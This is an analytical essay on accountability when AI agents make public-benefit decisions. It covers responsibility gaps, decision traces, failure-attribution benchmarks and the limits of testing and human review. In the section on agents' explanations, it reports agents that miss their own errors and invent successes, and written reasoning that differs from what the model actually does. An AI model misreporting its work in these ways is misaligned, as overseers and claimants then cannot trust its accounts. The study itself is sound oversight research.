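A shared correction duty would require an agency to record which bodies receive each piece of data and to tell them when the data changes. The recipients would then have to reconsider any decision that depended on it. Under European data protection law, an organisation that corrects personal data must normally already inform those it has disclosed the data to. That duty alone doesn't make the recipients reopen their decisions, which is what Esther would need. If a stronger duty raised each of five agencies' chance of reversing its decision from 90% to 99%, the chance that all five would do so would rise from 59% to 95%.

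The duty would create extra work, and a mistaken correction would spread as fast as a valid one. Agencies could limit the work by reconsidering only decisions that the changed record could have affected. Software could reverse a decision automatically when the change clearly favours the person and send all other cases to an official.

A correction duty would not have prevented Robodebt, because an accurate yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Agencies need to agree on what their data means before they exchange it. A yearly income figure could carry a field stating the period it covers, along with a rule against using it to determine earnings in any shorter period. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended legal advice on the whole exchange between the tax office and the welfare agency, and full documentation of every step in their data-matching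 programmes. It also recommended that the two welfare bodies share legal advice where their work overlapped, which might have exposed the problem with averaging sooner.

### A single point of appeal

With a single point of appeal, Esther could challenge all the decisions at once without first finding out which agency made the original mistake. The appeal body would need the power to order every agency involved to change its decision. A shared website or office would not be enough. The GovInsider article notes that officials behind a government's single digital "front door" may still have to work through several agencies' systems to resolve one request.

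Putting all appeals in one place is also risky. The Council of State decided final appeals in childcare benefit cases, and it approved the all-or-nothing approach for years. In Australia, the tribunal decided many individual cases correctly, but its decisions did not stop the scheme. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agencies identify important tribunal decisions and report them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions on social security.

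A correction duty should probably come first, because it can help people who don't know that anything has gone wrong. A single appeal body would be most useful when agencies disagree about the facts or about whose decision takes priority. It should publish its important rulings so that agencies can apply them to similar cases. People should still be able to appeal to a court when the appeal body is wrong.

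## Who is responsible when many agents and officials contribute

An appeal body can reverse a wrong refusal without deciding who was responsible for it, but somebody has to decide that if the office is to discipline anyone, recover money from a supplier or prevent the mistake from happening again. The office refused the woman's claim because the intake agent recorded that her condition began on 4 May, when it began on 5 April. Several parties may have contributed to that error, and each could blame the others. Suppose that one official had approved a form that didn't fix the order of day and month, and another had let the system accept dates that no doctor had confirmed. Suppose also that a manager had cancelled the sample checks to save money, the supplier had provided a model that guessed at ambiguous dates, and the minister had demanded faster decisions.

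So many officials contribute to the decisions of a modern state, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). AI agents make the problem worse by adding contributors that cannot bear blame.

### Causing, being blameworthy and having to answer

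The word "responsible" can mean having caused an outcome, being to blame for it, or having to answer for it. The intake agent caused the refusal, because the woman would have received the benefit if it had read the date correctly. Blame requires more than causation. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives the standard conditions, which are that a person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The official who approved the form may meet these conditions. Having to answer for the refusal is separate from blame, since the office must explain it to the tribunal even if all its staff were careful.

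Thompson argues that investigators could identify blameworthy individuals more often if they stopped accepting weak excuses such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excuses one person, it also excuses everyone who might have taken that person's place, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other acts that were enough by themselves. Suppose two managers both signed the order to cancel the sample checks, although one signature was enough. Both signatures count as causes because each would have been necessary without the other.

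He also limits the excuse of ignorance. To be responsible, executives don't need to have foreseen a particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. An official who lets software interpret dates should expect it to misread some of them, even if the official didn't foresee that it would confuse the day and the month in 5/4/2026.

An organisation can do far more harm than the faults of the people in it would explain. The corrupt conduct of two officials, for example, doesn't account for all the harm the Robodebt scheme did.

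Blaming only the organisation does not solve the problem either. According to Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), it treats all members as equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each did. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and the search for others at fault often stops. Thompson cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to judge individuals and blamed, among other things, a "failure of imagination". Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell whose job needed to change.

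Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem of many hands. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome, but none of them is responsible for it. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The woman's case looks more like fragmentation. One official is responsible for the ambiguous form and a manager for the missing checks, but nobody is responsible for the refusal as a whole.

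### Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which harm is done but no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create such gaps. He reasoned that their manufacturers and operators cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for it. In his view, society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

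In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) replies that the gap is hard to find and may not matter. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what the vehicle would do, but she is plainly to blame for not taking care. So if gaps exist, they can arise only when everyone took reasonable care and nobody meant harm. Careless or malicious people can still fairly be blamed, sued for damages and punished, so the gap does not remove their incentive to be careful. Königs adds that it may be just to make people pay for damage even when they are not to blame.

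This is a good answer to the fear that AI gives officials a general excuse. The manager who cancelled the sample checks can't escape blame by saying that the intake agent was unpredictable. But Königs addresses whether it is fair to blame someone, and he sets aside the problem of many hands, though he expects some of his points to apply to it. His reply also doesn't tell the woman why she was refused.

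Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that participants in the debate have treated several problems as one. The examples in this table apply their four gaps to the benefit office.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | All the officials took reasonable care, but the date was still wrong |
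| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to one another | An official signs a refusal and can't tell a colleague why it was right |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation to a forum | The tribunal asks about a fraud score that only the supplier's engineers understand |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or the ability or motivation to fulfil it | Engineers work on speed and nobody considers who might wrongly lose a benefit |

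Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies could produce a culpability gap even without AI. AI makes it easier for people to have a valid excuse, because the system is harder for them to predict and understand. Closing one gap may leave the others open. A law that guaranteed compensation would help the woman financially, but the official who signed her refusal still couldn't explain it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and fits what people can actually do.

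The public accountability gap is probably the most serious one for a public body. A tribunal needs reasons for a decision whether or not anyone was at fault, and Königs's argument about blame does not provide them.

### How much one vote contributes

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, first published in 2003, offers a way to measure how much each contributor mattered. An actor that was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. An actor that was a cause has a degree of

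1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on what that actor does.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Any one supporter's vote would become decisive only if five others switched, making the result 6 to 5. The number of switches needed, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the candidate instead wins by 6 to 5, k is 0 and each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of responsibility.

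When three eligibility agents unanimously refuse a claim under majority voting, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other agent would have to switch before its own vote could change the outcome. If the vote is 2 to 1, both agents in the majority have a degree of 1. If the office requires all three votes for a refusal, each agent has a degree of 1 after a unanimous refusal. The office can lower each agent's degree by enlarging the committee, even though this doesn't make a wrong refusal any less wrong. With 11 agents and a unanimous refusal under majority voting, each has a degree of 1/6.

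Unequal votes also change the degree of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three, with all 11 going to the same candidate. The first voter has a degree of 1. The second has a degree of 1/2, because those three votes would become decisive if the first voter split the eight evenly. An AI agent with a single weighted vote can't split it, so if one of three agents outweighs the other two combined, it has a degree of 1 and the others have 0, however they vote.

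The measure reveals little about fault. In the woman's case, the intake agent made the mistake and the eligibility agent calculated correctly, but both have a degree of 1. The eligibility agent gets this number because she would also have received the benefit if it had ignored its instructions and proposed a grant. The calculation also omits the officials who chose the form, the committee's size and its voting rule, unless somebody adds them.

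Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define an actor's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the actor should have expected from an action, given what the actor knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1, and the others' is 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

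Blame may depend more on what an actor should have known than on what the actor knew. Suppose an official approves a model update, thinking there is a 2% chance that it will cause wrong refusals, and it does. If her approval would be decisive in that event, her degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition is 0.02. If a routine test would have shown her that the chance was 80%, a tribunal could reasonably use 0.8 instead. Their definitions leave out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgement. They also don't determine who has to answer to the tribunal.

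### A theorem about loops of people and machines

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga, in *The Accountability Horizon*, presented a proof that it can be impossible to divide responsibility properly among the people and AI agents that contribute to an outcome. They require any such division to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability. Only a person or AI agent that had some causal effect on the outcome can have a share.
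- Foreseeability bound. No share can exceed the probability with which its holder could have predicted the outcome.
- Non-vacuity. At least one share must reach a fixed minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
- Completeness. The shares must add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy in four ways, each on a scale starting at 0. Epistemic autonomy is the degree to which the agent's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what the supervisor would approve. Evaluative autonomy is the distance between the agent's goals and the supervisor's. Social autonomy reflects how much of its communication with others the agent starts. The theorem uses only the product of epistemic and executive autonomy.

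It also applies only where people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. C_min is the smallest loop that contains at least one person and at least one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of participants in it, counting both. The impossibility arises when every AI agent in such loops has a product above

1 − 1/|C_min|.

Suppose the eligibility agent proposes decisions, the orchestrator chooses which ones an official sees, and the official's corrections go straight back to the eligibility agent. The loop has three participants, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The eligibility agent's executive autonomy is 0.875 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.8, so their product is 0.7. The orchestrator's product is higher.

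According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, no participant can then predict the loop's results with a probability above 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. The foreseeability bound therefore limits each participant's share of responsibility to 0.3, so the three can have at most 0.9 in total. Nobody outside the loop affected the result, so under attributability the rest cannot be assigned to an outsider. At least one tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned, which violates completeness.

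Most of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples fall below the threshold. The product is 0.175 for a hospital system with a three-member loop and 0.621 for a trading system, which crosses the threshold only when they raise its agents' autonomy. In their government example, 20 elected officials and staff use four AI systems to draft policy and summarise public comments. This system is exempt at any level of autonomy because the officials review the output without sending anything back in the same decision cycle. The benefit office would lose that exemption if its agents adapted to officials' corrections as they worked.

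### Problems with the theorem

Governments already make people answer for things they did not foresee. Under ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to parliament for a department's mistakes, including ones the minister knew nothing about. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. Under strict liability, a person or company pays for certain kinds of harm even after taking reasonable care. None of the three limits responsibility to what was foreseeable, so the theorem does not apply to them. A legislature might still have to extend vicarious liability to AI agents because they are not employees.

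The foreseeability bound is doubtful even as a rule about blame. Suppose a driver deliberately runs a red light, knowing that there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. The bound would give the driver at most 1% of the responsibility and leave almost all of it unassigned, although no AI was involved. Thompson's rule, that people should anticipate the probable kinds of mistake, is closer to how most people judge carelessness.

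The proof also has a gap because it treats a limit on how much a participant can know about an autonomous agent's behaviour as a limit on how well the participant can predict the result. If 90% of the claims in the loop end in refusal, the official can predict a refusal with 90% confidence while knowing nothing about the agent's reasoning, yet the proof puts the limit on prediction at 30%. One formula in the paper's appendix includes how often the outcome normally occurs, but the final limit leaves it out.

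If the benefit office added a fourth participant to its loop, with the same autonomy and no smaller loop present, the threshold would rise to 0.75. The four shares could then total 1.2, and there would no longer be a problem under the theorem, even though adding participants usually makes the problem of many hands worse. Tibebu and Shemtaga say in one passage that smaller loops leave fewer systems above the threshold, but their formula implies that smaller loops leave more systems above it, because the threshold is 0.5 for two participants and 0.9 for ten.

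Satisfying the axioms may not give the public anyone to question either, because AI agents can hold shares of the responsibility. The original loop's product is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the official can have at most 40% of the responsibility and the two AI agents must have at least 60%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the model on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but none were possible because the program calculated the missing responsibility with the same formula that defines the threshold. They acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency and that nobody has yet estimated these measures of autonomy in working systems. The model assumes that the connections among participants stay fixed and that each loop settles into a single stable result. It would have to be extended to cover agents that influence one another through a shared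 database, as the benefit office's agents do through stored precedents.

Some of Tibebu and Shemtaga's practical proposals don't depend on the proof. A public body can reduce its agents' autonomy, or stop agents from adapting to reviewers' corrections within the same round of decisions. In the benefit office, for example, the eligibility agent could use corrections only after officials approve them, once a month. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to groups as well as individuals, which would account for harm that arises only from their combined actions. They leave the details to another paper, and a government would still have to decide who speaks and pays on each group's behalf.

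### Naming an official, sharing liability or assigning roles

A government could name one official as responsible for each system before the system starts work. Thompson similarly proposes that an organisation designate overseers to monitor how it works and make or recommend changes. If the overseers fail to do this, everyone knows whom to blame. Naming the official in advance also avoids the question of whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do, which *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines.

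The official would need staff, technical knowledge and the power to suspend the system, and suspending it would be expensive. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and well informed, but he admits that these aims conflict, because overseers often learn most from colleagues who have become friends. Ministers and suppliers could evade responsibility by blaming the official, possibly for things outside the official's control. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* similarly warns that the nearest human operator may be the wrong person to hold liable. Officials could also evade responsibility by moving to another job before a slow failure was discovered.

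Joint liability would make the office and its suppliers each liable for a claimant's whole loss. Suppose the woman lost $6,000, and a court found the office, the model's supplier and the company that connected the agents equally responsible. She could collect the full amount from the office, which could then claim $2,000 from each company. If one of the companies had gone bankrupt, she would still receive the full amount.

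Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the risk, and some might refuse to bid. A supplier could avoid paying its share by limiting in the contract what the office can recover, or by signing through a subsidiary with few assets. The officials might not notice the cost, because the office would pay from public funds. The woman would get her money, but the court might never find out which official should have confirmed the date.

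The office could also decide in advance what each role must answer for. A simple list might look like this:

| Role | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Policy official | Thresholds, conditions and how the system interprets entries such as dates |
| Operations manager | Sample checks and suspending the system when it fails |
| Supplier | Changes to the model, and faults that the supplier knew about or should have found |
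| Corrections officer | Finding and correcting other cases with the same error |
| Head of the office | Everything that no other role covers |

In the woman's case, the policy official would answer for the ambiguous form and the operations manager for the cancelled checks. The corrections officer would have to look for other claimants whose dates the agents had reversed. Each would answer for work they could control, and nobody would have to calculate what percentage of the blame each person bore.

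This approach creates extra posts and paperwork, and the office would have to revise the list whenever it added an agent or changed a handoff. Thompson concedes that his proposal creates "more hands", though with more precisely defined responsibilities. The people who write the list could define their own roles narrowly, and a supplier could refuse duties that its contract doesn't mention. Responsibility could also fragment again, with every official performing a role correctly while the whole system fails. The head of the office should therefore answer for the combined result and for anything missing from the list.

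The best approach for a public office seems to be to assign roles in advance and adopt a rule that it compensates wrongly refused claimants without making them prove who was at fault. The office could then use joint liability to recover money from its suppliers. It should publish the list of who holds each role before the system starts, and keep the old versions, so that a tribunal or parliamentary committee can question whoever held each role when the mistake was made.

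## Reconstructing how a decision was made

If the office publishes who held each role, a tribunal knows which official to question. But that official can explain the refusal only if the office can reconstruct from the trace how its agents reached it.

### What a trace must hold

An appeal or audit needs six things for every action an agent takes. The entries here are for the intake agent that misread the woman's date.

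| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The scanned form with "5/4/2026", and any text the software added to it |
| Output | "Condition began 4 May 2026" |
| Tool use | Text recognition on page 2, which returned "5/4/2026" |
| Version | The release of the model and of the software around it |
| Instructions | "Extract the start date", with no date format |
| Principal | The benefit office, through the official who owns the agent |

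The trace should also show when each action happened, where the output went and any change an official made. It has to include every input, because an agent's output may depend on an earlier message or a stored precedent that nobody would think to look for.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed its process from evidence that lets others judge whether the process was adequate. A log that reads "fraud check completed" on all 100,000 files shows only that the office followed its process. Solozobov judges that hand-written rule systems can automatically supply five of the six parts of a good decision record, while systems of agents can supply none automatically. This rating comes from analysis rather than a test, but it suggests that an office using agents has to design the record deliberately.

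### The woman's appeal with and without the record

Suppose the woman appeals and the office has kept only its agents' outputs. The tribunal finds a case file that gives 4 May, hospital records that start on that date, a correct calculation of five and a half months, and a letter that matches them. The fraud score suggests she has been inconsistent about dates. The office could sincerely argue that she changed her story after the refusal.

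With the full trace, an official can compare the intake agent's input with its output and see that it swapped the day and month. The medical evidence agent's search request shows why the April report is missing, and the instructions did not specify a date format.

The tribunal might reach the right result from the application form alone, if someone thought to check it. The trace matters more for finding the cause and the other people affected.

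### Three ways reconstruction can fail

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may be unable to say which agent caused an outcome:

- The record is incomplete. The office kept the intake agent's output but not the form it read.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to find. The swapped date is one line among hundreds, and every later line is consistent with it.
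- No single step was decisive. A man's evidence is worth 16 points and he needs 15. Three agents each make a defensible judgement that costs him a point, so he ends with 13. Reversing any one of the judgements would leave him at 14, and the office would still refuse him.

Investigators often fail to find the hidden step even in complete records, so Reid and colleagues are too optimistic about that step when they say that better record-keeping solves the first two problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one trace may support several causal explanations, and that blaming the last visible error confuses the point where a failure was detected with its cause.

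### How often models find the decisive step

Failure attribution means finding which agent, at which step, caused a wrong outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark for it, Who&When. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each. Automated methods identified the correct agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the correct step in at most 14.2%, and some did worse than random guessing.

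The experts found the work slow as well. They spent a total of 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. At that speed, the benefit office would need about 1,700 hours a month to trace the 3,800 wrong outcomes that its final check misses.

Who&When contains agents' outputs but not their full inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with full traces. A model that could search the trace identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of runs and the step responsible in 30.3%. Removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered these figures to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered the step figure to 19%, so the missing inputs account for most of its fall.

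Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task in these tests. Without it, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%. Testing without the answer is closer to the position of a tribunal that doesn't yet know whether the claimant qualifies. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One. The model found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run and 8% of those in the first third, where the intake agent's mistake would be.

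Newer models do better, mostly on short traces. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) published results for several of them on Who&When in October. In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested a method that follows handoffs backwards from the final result instead of reading the whole trace. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had already assembled 1,140 failures with much longer traces, averaging 156 steps.

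| Source of result | Model | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 of its runs | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | All LongRCA runs | 52.3% | 23.6% |

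The accuracy figures for identifying the agent at fault look better than they are, because a run has far fewer agents than steps, which makes the agent easier to guess. On the full LongRCA set, always choosing the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the long Who&When runs but the right step in only 6.9%. The model often chose the right agent for the wrong reason, which would be of little use to a tribunal.

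Specialised training helps with this task. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (*ASCon*, 2026) trained a model that identified the right agent in 81.0% of test runs and the right step in 63.3%. But an automated process produced the labels for those runs, and an office would probably need many labelled failures of its own to get similar results.

### When the experts disagree

Most of these scores measure agreement with human labels, but annotators often disagree with each other. Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of LongRCA annotators chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. More than a third of the pairs chose steps that were more than 20 apart.

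In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases. They argue that several answers can be valid, since one expert may expect an agent to search the web first and another may expect it to write code. In their view, earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. An office could reasonably ask several models which steps may have failed and have an official check each one, but it shouldn't discipline anyone because a model named their agent.

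Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured causes without human labels. They re-ran two coding agents many times, each from points along its own failed runs, and counted how often they succeeded. If p is the chance of success at the start and V(t) is the chance after step t, that step's share of the loss is

(V(t − 1) − V(t))/p.

The shares add up to 1 over a failed run. Suppose the man's chance of receiving the benefit is 0.9 before any agent acts, and falls to 0.6, 0.2 and 0 after the three judgements. Their shares of the total drop are 33%, 44% and 22%. When no single step was decisive, these shares describe the failure better than naming one agent would, although they do not measure blame.

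Shen and colleagues also asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find the first mistake in 47 of one agent's failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the step where the chance of success fell most. The chance of success did not fall at all at about two thirds of the distinct steps the models identified. The two GPT-6 models reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Both agents in the experiment worked alone, and the first mistake in a run need not be the most damaging one. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a model's confident diagnosis.

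Re-running is hard to do routinely. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 re-runs for each of these 47 failures, and could rebuild the original conditions for only 70 of 94 runs. The benefit office would need the old model, instructions and precedents, and an isolated copy of the system that could not send letters or payments. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to keep old models available until the appeal period ends.

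### The point where failure became inevitable

Suppose the office adds a checking agent to compare each case file with the application form, and this agent misses the woman's swapped date. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, the system can still recover until that agent misses it. Under this definition, the decisive step is the checking agent's failure to catch the error, even though the intake agent misread the date.

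For the same trace, the LongRCA rule points to the intake agent instead, because it selects the step that introduced an error nobody repaired. Who&When also points to the intake agent, because it selects the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Chen and colleagues' definition is useful for engineers, who expect some errors and rely on checks to catch them. But it is awkward when the checker is a person. If an official who approves 200 refusals a day misses one date, that mistake counts as the decisive step, and the definition leaves out the agent that misread the form and the manager who set the workload. The definition also depends on whose duties an investigator counts, since somebody could in principle have reopened the file at any time before the letter went out.

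An office should record the origin of an error and every missed chance to correct it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three points in a run: the decisive error, the point after which the run never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. In the woman's case, the fraud-check agent found the conflicting dates before the checking agent approved the file, in time to correct the error, but the system treated them as evidence against her.

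In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) classify handoffs by whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed it on or repaired it. They tested the method on 1,228 failed runs. The classification raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where they measured its effect. A map of which steps relied on which others gave mixed results when used alone. The gain is modest, but the classification suits a public body because it records each agent's part in the failure instead of blaming a single agent.

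### Why an agent's explanation may not be the real reason

An agent's written explanation is another output of its model. It fits the case but may not describe the computation that produced the decision. The benefit office has a further problem because its decision-letter agent explains a refusal that a different agent, the eligibility agent, proposed.

Zheng and colleagues found a gap between what seven small open models stated and what their internal activations contained. They trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from a model's activations. With Qwen 7B on the short Who&When runs, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model directly. Some of the gap may exist because the classifier was trained on labelled examples, which the model did not receive when it answered. Larger models may behave differently.

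Agents can also miss their own errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents doing software, computer and scientific tasks. After a first mistake, agents never detected the error in 38.5% of runs, and some invented a success. Such an agent's explanation of what went wrong would be fluent but useless.

Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on. They still consider that reasoning one of the best available tools for understanding a decision, partly because a model can't solve some tasks without writing certain steps down. The office should keep the reasoning in the trace as evidence to check against the other records.

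### Reasons a forum can still demand

A tribunal does not need access to a model's inner workings to demand useful reasons. It can ask the office for:

- a finding on each condition of the benefit, and the document that supports it;
- the rule or threshold the office applied, and the name of whoever approved it;
- the facts that would have changed the result;
- an official's own justification for standing by the decision.

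The office can test the third item by repeatedly rerunning the woman's file with 5 April as the date and April's hospital report included. If nearly all the runs end in a grant, the date probably determined the refusal, even if the letter gave another reason. The trace can also disprove a stated reason. If the letter relies on a doctor's report that no agent opened, the decision cannot have been based on that report.

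These reasons justify the decision without describing what happened inside the model, and they are enough for the claimant to contest the refusal. Where the law requires reasons, the office should not substitute an agent's account of itself.

### Tying each agent to a principal

Investigators may identify the agent at fault but still be unable to tell who is accountable for it. Suppose 40 copies of the eligibility agent all use an account called "benefits-service". The log shows that the account proposed the refusal, but not which copy acted, what instructions it had or who was in charge of it. If the copies use an official's login instead, the proposal is logged under the name of someone who may never have seen the file.

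Reid and colleagues recommend a lasting identity for each copy of an agent, linked to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Each agent should have its own permissions in the organisation's access system. An agent that serves several teams should also record whom it is acting for in each task, because that may not always be its owner.

An identity record can show who was in charge of an agent, but not whether that person had the legal power to delegate the decision to it.

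### Limits on what an office can keep

The text of traces takes up little storage. A complete LongRCA log is about 53,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). At four characters per token, 100,000 such logs a month would take up about 20 gigabytes. Scanned documents are much larger. If each file contained 10 megabytes of scans and each of the five agents saved its own copy, the office would add 5 terabytes a month. Saving one copy and recording which version each agent read would reduce that to 1 terabyte.

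Reading the traces is harder than storing them. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that long-running agents produce too many logs for human review to be practical. Solozobov describes three levels of logging: a light record, a sampled record with some context, and a full record. If the office kept full traces for only a random 5% of cases, about 95% of the people who appealed would have an incomplete record. The office should therefore keep the full trace of every refusal until the appeal deadline has passed. For approvals, it could keep a light record and a random sample of full traces, so that auditors can compare similar cases.

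Privacy is the tighter limit on keeping full traces. They copy medical reports into logs, and more people may be able to open those logs than the case file. If the eligibility agent looked up similar decisions, the woman's trace also contains other claimants' diagnoses. The office can replace names with codes, restrict access and record everyone who opens a trace. The woman should be able to see that an earlier decision influenced hers without learning whose it was.

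Data protection law in many countries also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but an investigation into drift may need records from a year earlier. Model versions, instructions and thresholds contain almost no personal data, so the office can keep them much longer than claimants' files. But it can't re-run a case once it has deleted the claimant's inputs.

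## What testing and human review can catch

A trace helps after a decision has gone wrong. The office can also try to stop wrong decisions before the letters go out, by testing the agents before they handle real claims and by having officials check their work. Both methods catch some errors, but each misses others that more effort alone won't catch.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them. In January 2026, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether existing benchmarks could show a public body that an agent was fit for its work. They drew their criteria from research on public administration and automation:

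- Process. Each task is meaningful in itself, and some tasks depend on the results of others.
- Realism. The tasks, tools and data resemble the actual work, in realistic proportions.
- Public-sector relevance. The tasks occur in public bodies or have to meet the same requirements.
- Cost. The benchmark reports what the agent costs to run.
- Fairness. The benchmark reports how well the agent performs for different groups of people.

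Researchers collected more than 1,300 papers and used a language model to screen and classify them. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of benchmarks reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Eight process-based benchmarks covered public-sector work, in fields such as courts, logistics and security, but none dealt with benefit claims.

The language model was too lenient in labelling papers as process-based. In a sample that the researchers also labelled by hand, the model counted 27% as process-based and the researchers counted 9%. This leniency makes the finding that no benchmark qualified more convincing. But the model was stricter than the researchers about public-sector relevance, so it could have overlooked a suitable benchmark.

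An office that builds its own test should design it to check fairness, by including far more claims from small groups than a random sample would. For example, a random test of 1,000 files would include about ten claims in a language that 1% of claimants use. If the agents wrongly refused 10% of claims in that language, the test would still have a 35% chance of showing no such mistake.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

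In the case of the woman whose date the intake agent reversed, the other four agents would each have passed if tested separately, because a test that gives each agent a correct file doesn't create the conditions that led to her refusal.

Testing agents separately can also miss the effect of the messages they send each other. Such messages led Gong and colleagues' models to abandon some correct answers. But a group can also do better than its agents' separate scores suggest, as in Barrak's study.

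*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) recommends evaluating the whole system, with help from the staff who do the work, in a way that allows comparison with the existing human process. Without that comparison, an agency cannot tell whether an error rate of 4%, for example, is better or worse than what officials achieve now.

The benefit office could run complete applications through all five agents and plant errors in some of them, such as a reversed date or a missing page. If the final check caught 300 of 500 planted errors, the office could estimate that the check catches 60% of such errors, give or take about four percentage points. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of error the office planted. A one-day test also can't reveal drift, so the office would still need the monthly re-runs of old cases.

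### How many officials review takes

Reviewing 100,000 cases a month for five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, the work of 52 full-time officials at 160 hours a month. If officials instead spent five minutes on each of the four handoffs between agents and five on the final letter, the office would need about 260.

Five minutes a case is enough only for a narrow check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers checked applications for SNAP, the federal food-benefit programme. They took under five minutes a case when they looked only for errors in income. Broader checks took about 7.5 minutes, and at that rate the benefit office would need 78 officials instead of 52.

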